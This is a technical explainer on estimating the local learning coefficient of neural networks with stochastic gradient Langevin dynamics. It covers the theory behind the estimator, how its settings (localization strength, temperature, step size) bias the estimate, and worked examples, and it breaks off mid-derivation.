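# Estimating the local learning coefficient with SGLD: tuning, diagnostics and what goes wrong in black-box use

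## What does the estimator compute, and what is it supposed to measure?

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, is a number defined at a particular setting of a neural network's weights. It describes how fast the volume of nearby settings whose loss is almost as low shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameters give the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined the local version and proposed a way to estimate it in large networks.

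Researchers use the estimate, λ̂, to measure how complex a trained network is. When Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimate was lower and test accuracy was higher. Training loss had reached zero in most of the runs, so it could not be used to distinguish them. Others track the estimate during training. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes how it jumps when new internal structure forms.

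Starting from the trained weights, the software runs a noisy version of gradient descent, measures the average rise in loss, and multiplies it by a constant. It isn't obvious why the result should be related to volume.

### Loss, minima and volume

Let w stand for the network's d parameters, and let p(y|x, w) be the probability that the network gives to output y for input x. The training loss on n examples is

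L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w).

The population loss L(w) is the same average over the distribution the examples come from. Cross-entropy has this form, and so does mean squared error, up to constants. The LLC is a property of L, but for real data we can calculate only L_n, from the dataset.

A parameter w* is a local minimum if no nearby parameter has lower loss. The usual approximation to the loss near w* is a quadratic whose curvatures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This works if the loss curves upward in every direction. At a degenerate minimum, the loss is flat to second order in some directions, so the Hessian doesn't determine how the loss behaves along them. Even a network as small as y = w₂w₁x has degenerate minima. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged, so every minimum with nonzero weights lies on a curve of equally good ones.

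Now fix a small ball around w* in which no parameter has a lower loss, choose a tolerance δ, and let V(δ) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss is less than L(w*) + δ. As δ goes to zero this volume follows the law

V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (−log δ)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. The multiplicity m is a whole number that adds a slowly varying factor, which disappears when m = 1.

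Lau and colleagues give two examples with two parameters each. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below δ is a disc of radius √δ and area πδ, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the low-loss region is a cross that lies along both axes. Inside the square where both parameters are between −1 and 1, its area is 8δ^(1/4) − 4δ^(1/2). The first term dominates for small δ, so λ = 1/4. At δ = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the part of the cross inside the square has an area of 0.76, out of the square's total area of 4.

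The disc example generalizes. At a non-degenerate minimum with d parameters, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction grows like √δ, so its volume grows like δ^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The curvature affects only the constant c. All non-degenerate minima of a given network therefore have the same LLC, however sharp they are. Degenerate minima have an LLC of at most d/2, and often much less.

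λ cannot be computed from the Hessian alone when some curvatures are zero, as Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) explain in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*. In that case, the quadratic approximation predicts an infinite volume. Adding a small constant to the zero curvatures makes the predicted volume finite but still wrong, because the true volume depends on higher-order terms that the Hessian does not contain. For example, the losses w₁²w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of zeros at the origin, but their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4.

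We can also read λ as a number of bits. Specifying a parameter to within a region of volume V takes about −log₂ V bits, so halving an already small tolerance takes λ more bits, which is one bit for the disc and a quarter of a bit for the cross.

λ is rarely known exactly. The general method for computing it, resolution of singularities from algebraic geometry, is infeasible for an ordinary network. Formulas exist for some model families, including deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with no nonlinearity in between. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds an algorithm that finishes for every polynomial in two variables. These results don't cover an ordinary network with a million parameters, so its λ has to be estimated.

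### From a volume to an average loss

That route starts from Bayesian statistics. Give each parameter in the ball the weight exp(−nL_n(w)), which is its likelihood on the n examples, multiply by a prior density φ(w), and add everything up:

Z = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The free energy is F = −log Z. Only parameters whose loss lies within roughly 1/n of the minimum keep a noticeable share of the weight, and by the volume law they occupy a volume of about n^(−λ). So Z is roughly exp(−nL_n(w*)) · n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives

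F ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n.

Watanabe proved a precise version of this formula for singular models, under technical conditions. His version adds a term −(m−1) log log n and a random remainder that does not grow with n. In the non-degenerate case, λ is d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). *Math for AI safety* points out that the formula's link to learning is exact only for Bayesian learning, not for the stochastic gradient descent that trains real networks.

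Solving for λ gives (F − nL_n(w*)) / log n, which Lau and colleagues call the idealized estimator. It cannot be used directly because F contains an integral over every parameter of the network.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, showed how to replace the integral with an average. Put a factor β in front of the loss and define

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

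This is zero at β = 0 and equals F at β = 1. Its derivative at any β is the average of nL_n(w) over w drawn from the distribution proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w), so F is the integral of that average from β = 0 to β = 1. By the mean value theorem, the average equals F at some β between 0 and 1. Raising β, which physicists call an inverse temperature, concentrates the distribution on low losses, so the average falls and equals F at only one β. That β depends on the data and on the unknown true distribution, but Watanabe proved that it approaches 1/log n. Sampling at β = 1/log n and averaging nL_n(w) therefore gives the free energy to leading order.

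Substituting this average for F in the idealized estimator leads to

λ̂ = nβ · (average sampled loss − baseline loss),

where the baseline loss is the loss at w*, and nβ is n/log n.

A second argument gives the same formula directly. If the volume with a loss gap below δ is cδ^λ, then the volume with a gap close to δ is proportional to δ^(λ−1). The sampler weights this volume by exp(−nβδ). The average gap under the combined weight is a ratio of two standard integrals, which equals λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives λ. In a quadratic bowl, for example, each of the d directions contributes exactly 1/2 to λ.

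This second argument doesn't require β to be 1/log n, and Watanabe's theorem also covers β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀. Since β enters both the sampler and the estimator only through the product nβ, users set that product directly and usually call it the inverse temperature. For example, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses m/log m, where m is the batch size, because the sampler behaves better at that value.

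### The local posterior and the sampler

So far the sampler has had to stay inside a ball with a hard edge, which is awkward to enforce in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues replace the edge with a spring. They draw parameters from the local posterior,

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

in which the second term is a Gaussian prior centred on the trained parameter. The constant γ, the localization strength, sets how stiff the spring is. The average in the formula for λ̂ is an average over this distribution.

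To draw from it they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, introduced as a way to do Bayesian inference on large datasets. One update is

w ← w − (ε/2) · [nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + η,

where L_m is the loss on a random batch of m examples, ε is the step size, and η is fresh Gaussian noise with variance ε in every coordinate. The gradient term pushes the parameter downhill, the spring pulls it toward w*, and the noise knocks it about. Without the noise the chain would settle at a minimum. With noise of just this size, and small enough steps, the pushes and knocks balance so that the chain spends its time in each region in proportion to the local posterior.

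Older samplers compute a gradient over the whole dataset at every step and use an accept-or-reject test to correct the error from moving in finite jumps. SGLD does neither, so a step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training. Lau and colleagues save more compute by reusing each batch loss, which the gradient calculation already produces, as an estimate of the full loss at that step.

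In outline, the whole procedure is this:

```
input: trained parameter w*, dataset, settings γ, nβ, ε, m, T, B, C

baseline = loss at w* on the full dataset

for each of C chains:
    w = w*
    for t = 1 to T:
        draw a batch of m examples
        compute the batch loss at w and its gradient g
        if t > B: record the batch loss
        w = w - (ε/2) * (nβ*g + γ*(w - w*)) + sqrt(ε) * standard normal noise
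    estimate = nβ * (mean recorded loss - baseline)

return the mean of the C estimates, and each one separately
```

Suppose the baseline loss is 2.0, the recorded losses average 3.5, and nβ is 30. The estimate is then 30 × (3.5 − 2.0) = 45. This calculation involves no volume or exponent, so interpreting 45 as a volume exponent relies entirely on the theory above.

### The settings

The user can choose seven numbers. The introductory example on the package page of devinterp, *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*, sets four of them: a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30, four chains and 200 draws per chain. It returns the mean estimate, the estimate from each chain and the loss at every step. Localization strength and batch size don't appear in the example.

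Published settings differ widely. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared samplers on deep linear networks whose true coefficients they could calculate, and kept Watanabe's β = 1/log n with a million data points. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) chose their settings from a calibration sweep. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists separate settings for single attention heads, layers and whole models; the table gives those for one head.

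| Setting | What it sets | Hitchcock and Hoogland | Carroll and colleagues | *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization strength, γ | Stiffness of the pull toward w* | 1 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| Inverse temperature, nβ | Weight on the loss, and the factor that multiplies the loss gap | about 72,400 | 30 | 1.77 |
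| Step size, ε | Size of each update and variance of its noise | a range of values | 0.00005 | 0.000025 |
| Batch size, m | Examples behind each gradient and each recorded loss | 500 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Chain length, T | Updates in one run | 50,000 | 4,000 | 160 |
| Burn-in, B | Early updates to leave out of the average | 45,000 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Number of chains, C | Separate runs from the same w* | 1 | 8 | 2 |

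The values of nβ span a factor of about 40,000. The same row can also mean different things in different columns. The last column lists a burn-in of 100 steps, but the statistic in that work averages over all 160 updates, including the burn-in. Because the models and losses also differ, the table can't show which choice is best, but it does show that "the LLC estimate" is not one fixed measurement. Hoogland and van Wingerden warned, when they introduced the method to a wider audience, that λ̂ depends on these settings even though the true coefficient does not.

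### Where λ and the printed number can part

Six substitutions separate the exponent in the volume law from the number the estimator reports. Each replaces something that can't be computed with something that can, and each can fail while the others hold.

λ describes the population loss L, but the SGLD chain runs on the empirical loss L_n. By Watanabe's theorem, the resulting error shrinks as n grows, but only slowly. When the model can represent the true distribution, the leading random error in λ̂ at β = 1/log n has a standard deviation below √(λ/(2 log n)). For some models, including non-degenerate ones, that term vanishes. With λ = 100 and a million examples, the bound is about 1.9, which is tolerable. Halving the bound would take 10²⁴ examples.

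The baseline raises a related problem. In the theory, w* minimizes L, but a trained network is at best near a minimum of L_n, and its training loss is lower because it was fitted to that dataset. Watanabe says explicitly that the fitted parameter's loss is not an appropriate replacement for the loss at w* in singular models, where the two can differ much more than in regular models. Lau and colleagues make the replacement anyway. In their tests on deep linear networks, estimates at trained parameters were about as accurate as estimates at true minima. For other architectures, there is no known value to check the estimates against.

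The volume law holds in the limit as δ goes to zero, but the estimator uses a finite temperature. A chain at inverse temperature nβ visits parameters whose loss is about λ/(nβ) above the baseline. In the example with an estimate of 45, this excess loss was 1.5, nearly as large as the baseline itself. The volume may follow a different power law at that excess loss than it does close to zero.

The estimator replaces the bounded ball around w* with a Gaussian penalty whose strength is set by γ. Lau and colleagues show that their average matches the free energy of the penalised problem to leading order. They only conjecture that the coefficient in this free energy equals λ, and they leave the conditions on γ for future work. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the proven version requires a bounded neighbourhood in which no parameter has a lower loss than w* and no parameter with the same loss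 has a smaller coefficient. A Gaussian has no boundary, so the sampler can reach parameters with a lower loss than w*, and the estimate can therefore be negative.

Finite steps approximate a continuous motion. Welling and Teh argued that SGLD is correct when the step size shrinks toward zero during the run, but LLC estimation normally keeps it constant. The effect is easy to work out for a single parameter in a quadratic bowl of curvature h, with exact gradients and no spring. The chain then settles into a distribution that is too wide, and the estimate is not 1/2 but

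(1/2) / (1 − εnβh/4).

For small steps the error is negligible. As εnβh approaches 4 the estimate grows without limit, and beyond that point the chain diverges. A network's loss has different curvatures in different directions, and the direction with the highest curvature limits the step size for all of them. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) accordingly describes the SGLD-based estimator as probably biased even for infinitely long chains, by an amount that depends on ε.

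Real chains are also finite. Each one starts at w*, where the loss gap is zero, and the loss rises before it levels off. If the average includes this rise, or the chain stops before the loss levels off, λ̂ comes out too low. No theorem establishes how long a chain must be at a degenerate minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland surveyed the existing convergence proofs and found that they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient exceeds that limit once there are two or more layers. Earlier work had shown that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. SGLD still recovers good values on many such networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland list the reason as an open problem. Since a short chain lowers the estimate and a large step raises it,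 the two errors can also cancel, so a plausible value is weak evidence that either error is small.

Batch noise affects the estimate in two ways. First, it adds to the noise in each update. The deliberate noise has variance ε, and the random choice of examples adds (ε²/4)(nβ)²s²/m in each direction, where s² is the variance of the gradient across examples. This extra noise stays small relative to the deliberate noise when steps are small and batches are large. A high nβ increases it, and the chain then behaves as if it were hotter than its settings imply. Second, batch noise can add error to the baseline loss that the estimator subtracts. Lau and colleagues compute the baseline on the full dataset, but Hitchcock and Hoogland use the loss on the chain's first batch. Any error in the baseline is multiplied by nβ in the estimate, so a baseline that is off by 0.001 shifts λ̂ by 0.03 when nβ is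 30 and by 72 when nβ is 72,400.

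## How do localization strength and temperature change the quantity being estimated?

Even if a sampler drew exact, independent samples from the local posterior, with no error from step size, chain length or batch noise, the estimate λ̂ would still depend on γ and nβ, because both appear in the formula for the local posterior. Each pair of settings defines its own quantity, and for well-behaved losses that quantity approaches λ as nβ goes to infinity. For two simple losses we can calculate the dependence exactly and see how far ordinary settings are from the limit.

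### A quadratic bowl

Take a non-degenerate minimum where the loss is L(w*) + ½ Σ h_i x_i². Here x_i is the distance from w* along the i-th direction and h_i is the curvature in that direction. The local posterior becomes

p(x) ∝ exp(−½ Σ (nβh_i + γ) x_i²),

so each x_i is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ). The average loss gap from that direction is ½h_i times the variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

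λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ).

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives a more general formula that allows the loss to slope at w* and reduces to this one when the slope is zero.

Without the spring, every direction would contribute ½. The spring multiplies each ½ by a fraction that depends on how h_i compares with γ/nβ. A direction whose curvature equals γ/nβ contributes ¼. A direction with ten times that curvature contributes 10/11 of its ½, and one with a tenth of it contributes 1/11 of its ½. The ratio γ/nβ therefore acts as a soft cutoff, so the estimate counts directions that curve much more than γ/nβ and mostly leaves out those that curve much less.

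A bowl whose three directions have curvatures 10, 1 and 0.01 has a true coefficient of 1.5. With nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the cutoff is 0.033 and the three fractions are 0.997, 0.968 and 0.231. The estimate is 1.10 because the shallowest direction is mostly left out. With the same nβ and γ = 100, the cutoff rises to 3.3, which is also above the second curvature, and the estimate drops to 0.49. Raising nβ instead brings the estimate close to 1.5. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, n/log n is about 4,621, and setting nβ to this value with γ = 1 gives an estimate of 1.49.

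When γ is much larger than every nβh_i, we can drop nβh_i from the denominators, and the formula becomes

λ̂ ≈ nβ · trace(H) / (2γ),

where H is the Hessian and its trace is the sum of the curvatures. This is an ordinary measure of average sharpness. Unlike the true λ, it grows in proportion to every curvature. Lau and colleagues point out that an older family of flatness measures, which add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the weights and record the rise in loss, reduces to ½σ² · trace(H). They contrast it with the LLC, whose posterior is not Gaussian at a degenerate minimum. But a stiff enough spring makes the posterior nearly Gaussian whatever the loss looks like, with σ² = 1/γ, and the contrast disappears. They do warn that too large a γ can overwhelm the gradient of the loss and destroy the sampler's sensitivity to the local geometry. For chains that wander to lower loss or blow up,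 they advise keeping γ between 1 and 10 while lowering the step size and lengthening the chain.

Whether a given γ is large depends on nβ and on the network's curvatures. Hitchcock and Hoogland's settings for deep linear networks, γ = 1 and nβ of about 72,400, put the cutoff near 0.000014. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports using γ = 300 and nβ = 10 on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Those settings put the cutoff at 30 and would give an estimate of 0.14 in the three-direction bowl.

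The cutoff also makes the estimate depend on sharpness between the two extremes. If we divide all three curvatures in the example by ten, λ stays at 1.5, but the estimate at nβ = 30 and γ = 1 falls from 1.10 to 0.87. Two networks with equal coefficients can therefore get different estimates under identical settings. Rewriting a network in different coordinates can also change its estimate, even though Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss. This happens because the localization term measures ordinary distance in weight space, which a change of variables can stretch in one direction and shrink in another. The dependence on coordinates disappears only as the cutoff goes to zero.

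An experiment on grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data early but starts to generalize only much later, gives some idea of where real settings fall. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with a squared activation on addition modulo a prime. They tracked λ̂, with γ = 5 and nβ = 30, and an estimate of the Hessian's trace. The two curves stayed close until the end of the grokking phase, after which λ̂ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. If the spring had dominated in every direction throughout training, λ̂ would have stayed proportional to the trace, so the spring did not dominate in every direction by the end. The quadratic formula allows this because a direction far above the cutoff already contributes almost all of its ½ to λ̂, so further sharpening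 raises the trace but barely changes λ̂.

### A degenerate minimum

In the bowl, removing the spring would solve the problem, because with γ = 0 the formula gives 1.5 at any temperature. At a degenerate minimum, this can fail. For example, the loss u²v² has coefficient ½ and multiplicity m = 2. It is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross. Without a spring or some other boundary, the weight exp(−nβu²v²) has an infinite integral because the arms of the cross extend forever, so there is no distribution to sample from.

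With a spring centred on the crossing point, Cai obtains an exact answer. Written in terms of γ and nβ, it is

λ̂ = ½ + z(1 − K₁(z)/K₀(z)), with z = γ²/(8nβ),

where K₀ and K₁ are modified Bessel functions, which standard numerical libraries provide. When z is small, this is close to

λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577).

At nβ = 30 and γ = 1 the exact value is about 0.33, a third below the truth. Cai's experiments use a much lower temperature (nβ = 10,000) and a weaker spring (width 2, which corresponds to γ = ¼), centred slightly off the crossing point, at (0.2, 0.2). Numerical integration for this setup gives 0.43, which is still 14 percent too low.

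Further increases in nβ raise the value extremely slowly. With γ = 1, the approximate formula gives 0.45 when nβ is about 54 million and 0.49 when nβ is about 3 × 10⁴².

The reason is how the samples spread along the arms. Averaging over v gives u a density proportional to exp(−γu²/2)/√(2nβu² + γ). Between roughly √(γ/2nβ) and 1/√γ, this density falls off like 1/|u|, so each tenfold range of distances has equal probability. The spring strongly affects samples in the outermost range and has little effect on those closer in. Cai shows that the shortfall is exactly the average of the spring term in u: λ̂ = ½ − (γ/2) · average of u². To halve the share of samples in the outermost range, we have to double the number of tenfold ranges, and each added range requires increasing nβ by a factor of 100.

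This is the effect of the logarithmic factor in the volume law at finite temperature. In the bowl, where m = 1, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/(nβ) once all the curvatures are above the cutoff.

The table gives both examples at several settings. All values assume a perfect sampler and a spring centred on the minimum.

| nβ | γ | Bowl with curvatures 10, 1 and 0.01 (true value 1.5) | u²v² (true value 0.5) |
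|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.43 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| 4,621 | 100 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| 4,621 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.41 |

Raising nβ from 30 to 3,000 and γ from 1 to 100 leaves the ratio γ/nβ unchanged, and the bowl's estimate stays the same. The estimate for u²v², however, falls from 0.33 to 0.11. It depends on nβ/γ² instead, because this loss grows with the fourth power of distance while the spring's penalty grows with the square. A real network may have directions of both kinds, so no single ratio of the two settings captures their effect. With γ = 100 and nβ = 30, the estimate for u²v² is almost zero. The Hessian is zero at the crossing point, so the loss hardly rises in the small region where a stiff spring holds the sampler.

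### Why a stable estimate can still be wrong

If we vary γ to look for a range where the estimate stops changing, we may find one where the estimate is wrong. Suppose a bowl has just two directions, with curvatures 100 and 0.0001, and nβ = 30. As γ goes from 30 down to 0.1, the estimate stays between 0.49 and 0.52, but the true value is 1. The estimate is flat because neither curvature is near the cutoff anywhere in that range, and it is too low because it includes only the steeper direction.

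Cai's sweep on u²v² has a flat range with a different cause. With nβ = 10,000 and five trials at each width, the average loss gap above the true minimum, multiplied by nβ, was 0.39 at a width of 1 and stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 up to a width of 50. According to the exact formula, it should have kept rising to about 0.46. The spread between trials, about 0.07, could account for that difference, but chance doesn't explain why the averages for widths of 10, 20 and 50 agree to four decimal places. In 100,000 steps of the size Cai used, a freely diffusing chain travels a distance of about 1, so a spring much wider than that has almost no effect, and the length of the chain limits the region instead. Cai, too, describes the flat range as a useful observation about this sampler and toy problem, not as proof that the answer is independent of the width.

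At small widths the same sweep gives values that are too high. With a width of 0.05, or γ = 400, the result was 1.73, more than three times the true coefficient. The localization term was centred at (0.2, 0.2), where the loss is above its minimum, and it was strong enough to keep the chain near that point.

Localization strength has a large effect on estimates for real networks. Cai trained five small networks to classify MNIST's handwritten digits and applied the usual estimate after 40 and 100 passes through the data, with the loss at each checkpoint as baseline. Between the two checkpoints, the estimate rose by an average of 47.5 with the narrowest localization, and by 120.7, 261.1 and 417.0 with successive doublings of the localization width. The estimate rose for all five networks at all four widths. Part of the difference in size may come from the sampler, since Cai kept the step size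 fixed while changing the localization width.

### The theoretical temperature and the one people use

For 50,000 examples, Watanabe's β = 1/log n gives nβ of about 4,621. Cullen and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues, and the devinterp example all use 30 instead. The lower value makes SGLD easier to run because the largest stable step size is inversely proportional to nβ, so it is about 150 times larger at 30 than at 4,621.

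For a theoretical justification, Chen and Murfet cite Watanabe's theorem for β = β₀/log n, where β₀ is a positive constant. To leading order, the average of nL_n(w) at that temperature is

nL_n(w*) + λ log n / β₀.

Subtracting the baseline and multiplying by β cancels both β₀ and log n, leaving λ. Setting β₀ = 1 is necessary only for estimating the free energy itself. When estimating λ, a smaller β₀ reduces the leading random error from the finite dataset, which is proportional to √β₀.

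But the theorem describes the limit as n grows with β₀ fixed, which requires nβ to grow in proportion to n/log n. If a user instead keeps nβ at 30, β₀ goes to zero as the dataset grows, falling from 0.0065 with 50,000 examples to 0.0004 with a million. The theorem then no longer applies, and the estimate approaches the finite-temperature quantity for the population loss at nβ = 30. In the three-direction bowl with γ = 1, that quantity would be 1.10, however much data we collect.

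The theorem does not bound the error for a single dataset. Any positive nβ equals β₀n/log n for some β₀, so a guarantee of accuracy at fixed n would apply at every temperature, which the examples above rule out. Whether nβ = 30 is large enough depends on the loss, in particular on whether the volume law already holds at a loss gap of about λ/30. For a network with λ = 100, that gap is 3.3, compared with 0.02 at the theoretical temperature. A cross-entropy loss 3.3 above the baseline can mean that the network has lost most of what it learned.

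In their appendix, Cullen and colleagues recommend raising nβ before adding a spring, since a larger nβ also keeps the sampler near w* without changing the target the way γ does. This doesn't work in directions where the loss is exactly flat, because no value of nβ keeps the sampler near w* along them. At finite temperature, the error for a minimum of multiplicity m is −(m−1)/log(nβ) to leading order. To correct for it, they suggest estimating at several temperatures, fitting a straight line to the estimates against 1/log(nβ), and taking the line's value at 1/log(nβ) = 0.

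We can try this on the two examples, using the estimates at nβ = 30 and nβ = 4,621 with γ = 1. For u²v², which has the kind of error the correction is designed for, the line gives 0.46, which is better than either estimate but still below the true value of 0.5. For the bowl it gives 1.75, although the true value is 1.5, the maximum for any minimum with three parameters. The bowl has m = 1, so it has no logarithmic error to remove, and the line wrongly corrects for the effect of localization instead. The correction therefore needs a multiplicity above 1 and weak localization, and a user usually can't confirm that the multiplicity is above 1.

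A sweep over temperatures is still worth having, and one chain already contains some of the information. Cai's formulas give the mean and the variance of the loss as successive derivatives of the same free energy. It follows that

slope of λ̂ against log(nβ) = λ̂ − (nβ)² · variance of the sampled loss,

for a perfect sampler and a fixed baseline. In the bowl at nβ = 30 and γ = 1 the right-hand side is 1.10 − 0.99, or about 0.11. Doubling nβ should then raise the estimate by about 0.07, and the actual increase is 0.08. The variance has to be that of the full loss. Batch losses add their own noise, which made up 77.5 percent of the uncorrected variance in Cai's MNIST networks after 40 passes. Cai removes it by evaluating many batches at each sampled point and subtracting the variation between them.

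A small slope, like a flat range in γ, doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. For u²v² at nβ = 10,000 and γ = ¼, the mean gives an estimate of 0.4296 and the variance gives 0.4246, so the slope is only 0.005. The estimate from the mean is still 0.07 below the true value.

### Temperature as resolution

Chen and Murfet propose that, for language models, the temperature sets how fine a structure the estimate can resolve. This is a more favourable view of finite temperature, which has so far looked like a source of error.

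For contexts and continuations of fixed length, they first put the probability of each continuation given each context in a table. They then use singular value decomposition to break the table into simple components, called modes, ordered by strength. In the Pile, a large text collection, one strong mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the next word "to". For a simple pair of words, the mode's strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so rare pairs give weak modes. Removing all modes below some strength leaves a simplified data distribution.

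Their main theorem compares two estimates at the same w*, one using the real data and the other using the simplified data. The proof follows two SGLD chains that start together and receive identical noise. At each step the gradients from the two datasets differ a little, which pushes the chains apart. The spring draws both toward w*, and so toward each other. Curvature in the loss can work against the spring. If the spring is stronger, the distance between the chains stays bounded, and so does the difference between their losses. With a constant step size, and leaving out small margins, the two estimates differ by less than

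nβ · Q · A / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβB

with high probability. A bounds the difference between the two gradients, and B the difference between the two losses. M bounds how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, so it is at least as large as the biggest curvature. Q bounds how fast the loss itself changes. Since nβ appears throughout, a higher value needs smaller A and B to keep the same bound. Fewer modes can then be removed without a visible effect. Chen and Murfet conclude that raising nβ brings rarer patterns into the estimate.

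The theorem takes A and B as given and doesn't show that they are small for a trained transformer. Chen and Murfet argue that they plausibly are, because a network that hasn't yet learned coarse distinctions should have little gradient for learning finer ones. Their argument about B relies on treating all the removed modes as simple word pairs. The proof also needs large batches, which they call a weakness because SGLD is meant to use small ones. It also requires all the chains to stay inside a region where the bounds hold.

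The condition on the localization strength γ is the most restrictive. The theorem requires nβM < γ, which for the Pythia settings means the curvature M must be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers. They cite a trained image classifier with 270,000 parameters whose largest curvature was about 150, five times this limit. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, which they consider feasible.

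In the quadratic formula, nβM < γ means that every curvature lies below the cutoff, so each direction of a bowl contributes less than ¼ and the whole estimate is less than half of the true λ. Where the theorem applies, the spring therefore dominates in every direction and λ̂ is already approaching the trace measure. At the more common setting of nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the theorem applies only if no curvature exceeds 1/30. The theorem supports the claim that heavily localized estimates are insensitive to weak patterns in the data, provided A and B are small. It doesn't establish that such estimates are close to the learning coefficient of the simplified distribution. Because it gives only an upper bound, it also can't show that the estimate detects strong modes.

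The idea of resolution holds without the theorem. Adding 0.00005(u² + v²) to the loss u²v² makes the minimum non-degenerate and raises λ from ½ to 1. At nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the estimate changes by about 0.001, because the added curvature is 0.0001 and begins to matter only when nβ reaches about 10,000. λ is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, so arbitrarily small features of the loss can change it, but they have almost no effect on an estimate at finite temperature. If those features come from rare patterns that a network never learned, the user may want to ignore them. The estimate then describes the network at a particular scale, which has to be reported with it.

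Chen and Murfet also use this to explain why estimates look sensible at parameters that are not minima of the population loss, which is probably the usual case for language models. Such a parameter might still be a minimum of the loss on the simplified data, which contains only the patterns the network has learned. They call this more reasonable than the original assumption but don't claim to have settled the question.

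If temperature sets the resolution, estimates at several temperatures should reveal more than an estimate at one. Chen and Murfet credit Vaintrob with emphasizing in 2025 that how the estimate varies with temperature could matter for interpreting neural networks. Their own theory suggests that a change in the estimate between two temperatures might point to patterns visible at only one of them. They noted at the time that studies of transformers had hardly examined the effect of β beyond choosing a workable setting. The localization term complicates comparisons across temperatures, because changing nβ at fixed γ also moves the curvature cutoff.

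### The γ sweep in the grokking experiments

Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler's settings, including γ, on one trained network and found that the estimates differed by orders of magnitude. At each of several step sizes, the relationship between γ and the estimate was log-linear. They consider this consistent with theory, arguing that the volume of parameters grows exponentially as γ decreases.

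The quadratic formula also predicts a strong dependence on γ, but for another reason. Lowering γ lowers the cutoff γ/nβ, so shallower directions begin to count. "Log-linear" can describe two different shapes, and the formula can produce both. If λ̂ is linear in log γ, the curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold reduction in γ brings in the same number of new directions and adds ½ to λ̂ for each. If log λ̂ is linear in log γ, the formula restricts the slope to between −1 and 0. The slope reaches −1 when the localization term dominates in every direction and λ̂ is nβ · trace(H)/(2γ). This second shape fits more naturally with estimates that vary by orders of magnitude. The formula can't produce exponential decay in γ over a wide range, because no term in it falls faster than 1/γ.

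In the bowl, the growth in volume as γ falls doesn't explain the growth in λ̂. A spring in d dimensions confines the sampler to a volume proportional to γ^(−d/2), a power of γ rather than an exponential. More importantly, the region keeps widening in an exactly flat direction as γ falls, but the loss doesn't rise there, so the direction adds nothing to λ̂. In a direction with curvature h_i, the region stops widening once γ is well below nβh_i, and the contribution levels off at ½, so λ̂ stays below d/2 even if the volume grows without limit.

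In a real network, weaker localization may also let the sampler reach regions where the loss rises faster than a quadratic. Chain length may matter too. The standard settings in the same experiments are a step size of 0.0001, γ = 5 and chains of 700 steps, including burn-in. With these settings and the SGLD update given earlier, a chain needs about 4,000 steps to settle in a flat direction. If the sweep also used chains of about 700 steps, some of its estimates depend on how far the sampler had moved when it stopped, as well as on the local posterior.

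## How should the step size and the chain length be chosen?

For a quadratic bowl, we can calculate the errors caused by large steps and short chains, and then work out which directions a published chain was long enough to measure.

### The step-size error

The formula given earlier for this error left out the spring. To include it, take one direction with curvature h, and let x be the distance from w* along it. The loss and the spring together pull x back with strength p = nβh + γ. With exact gradients, one SGLD update is

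x ← (1 − εp/2) · x + η,

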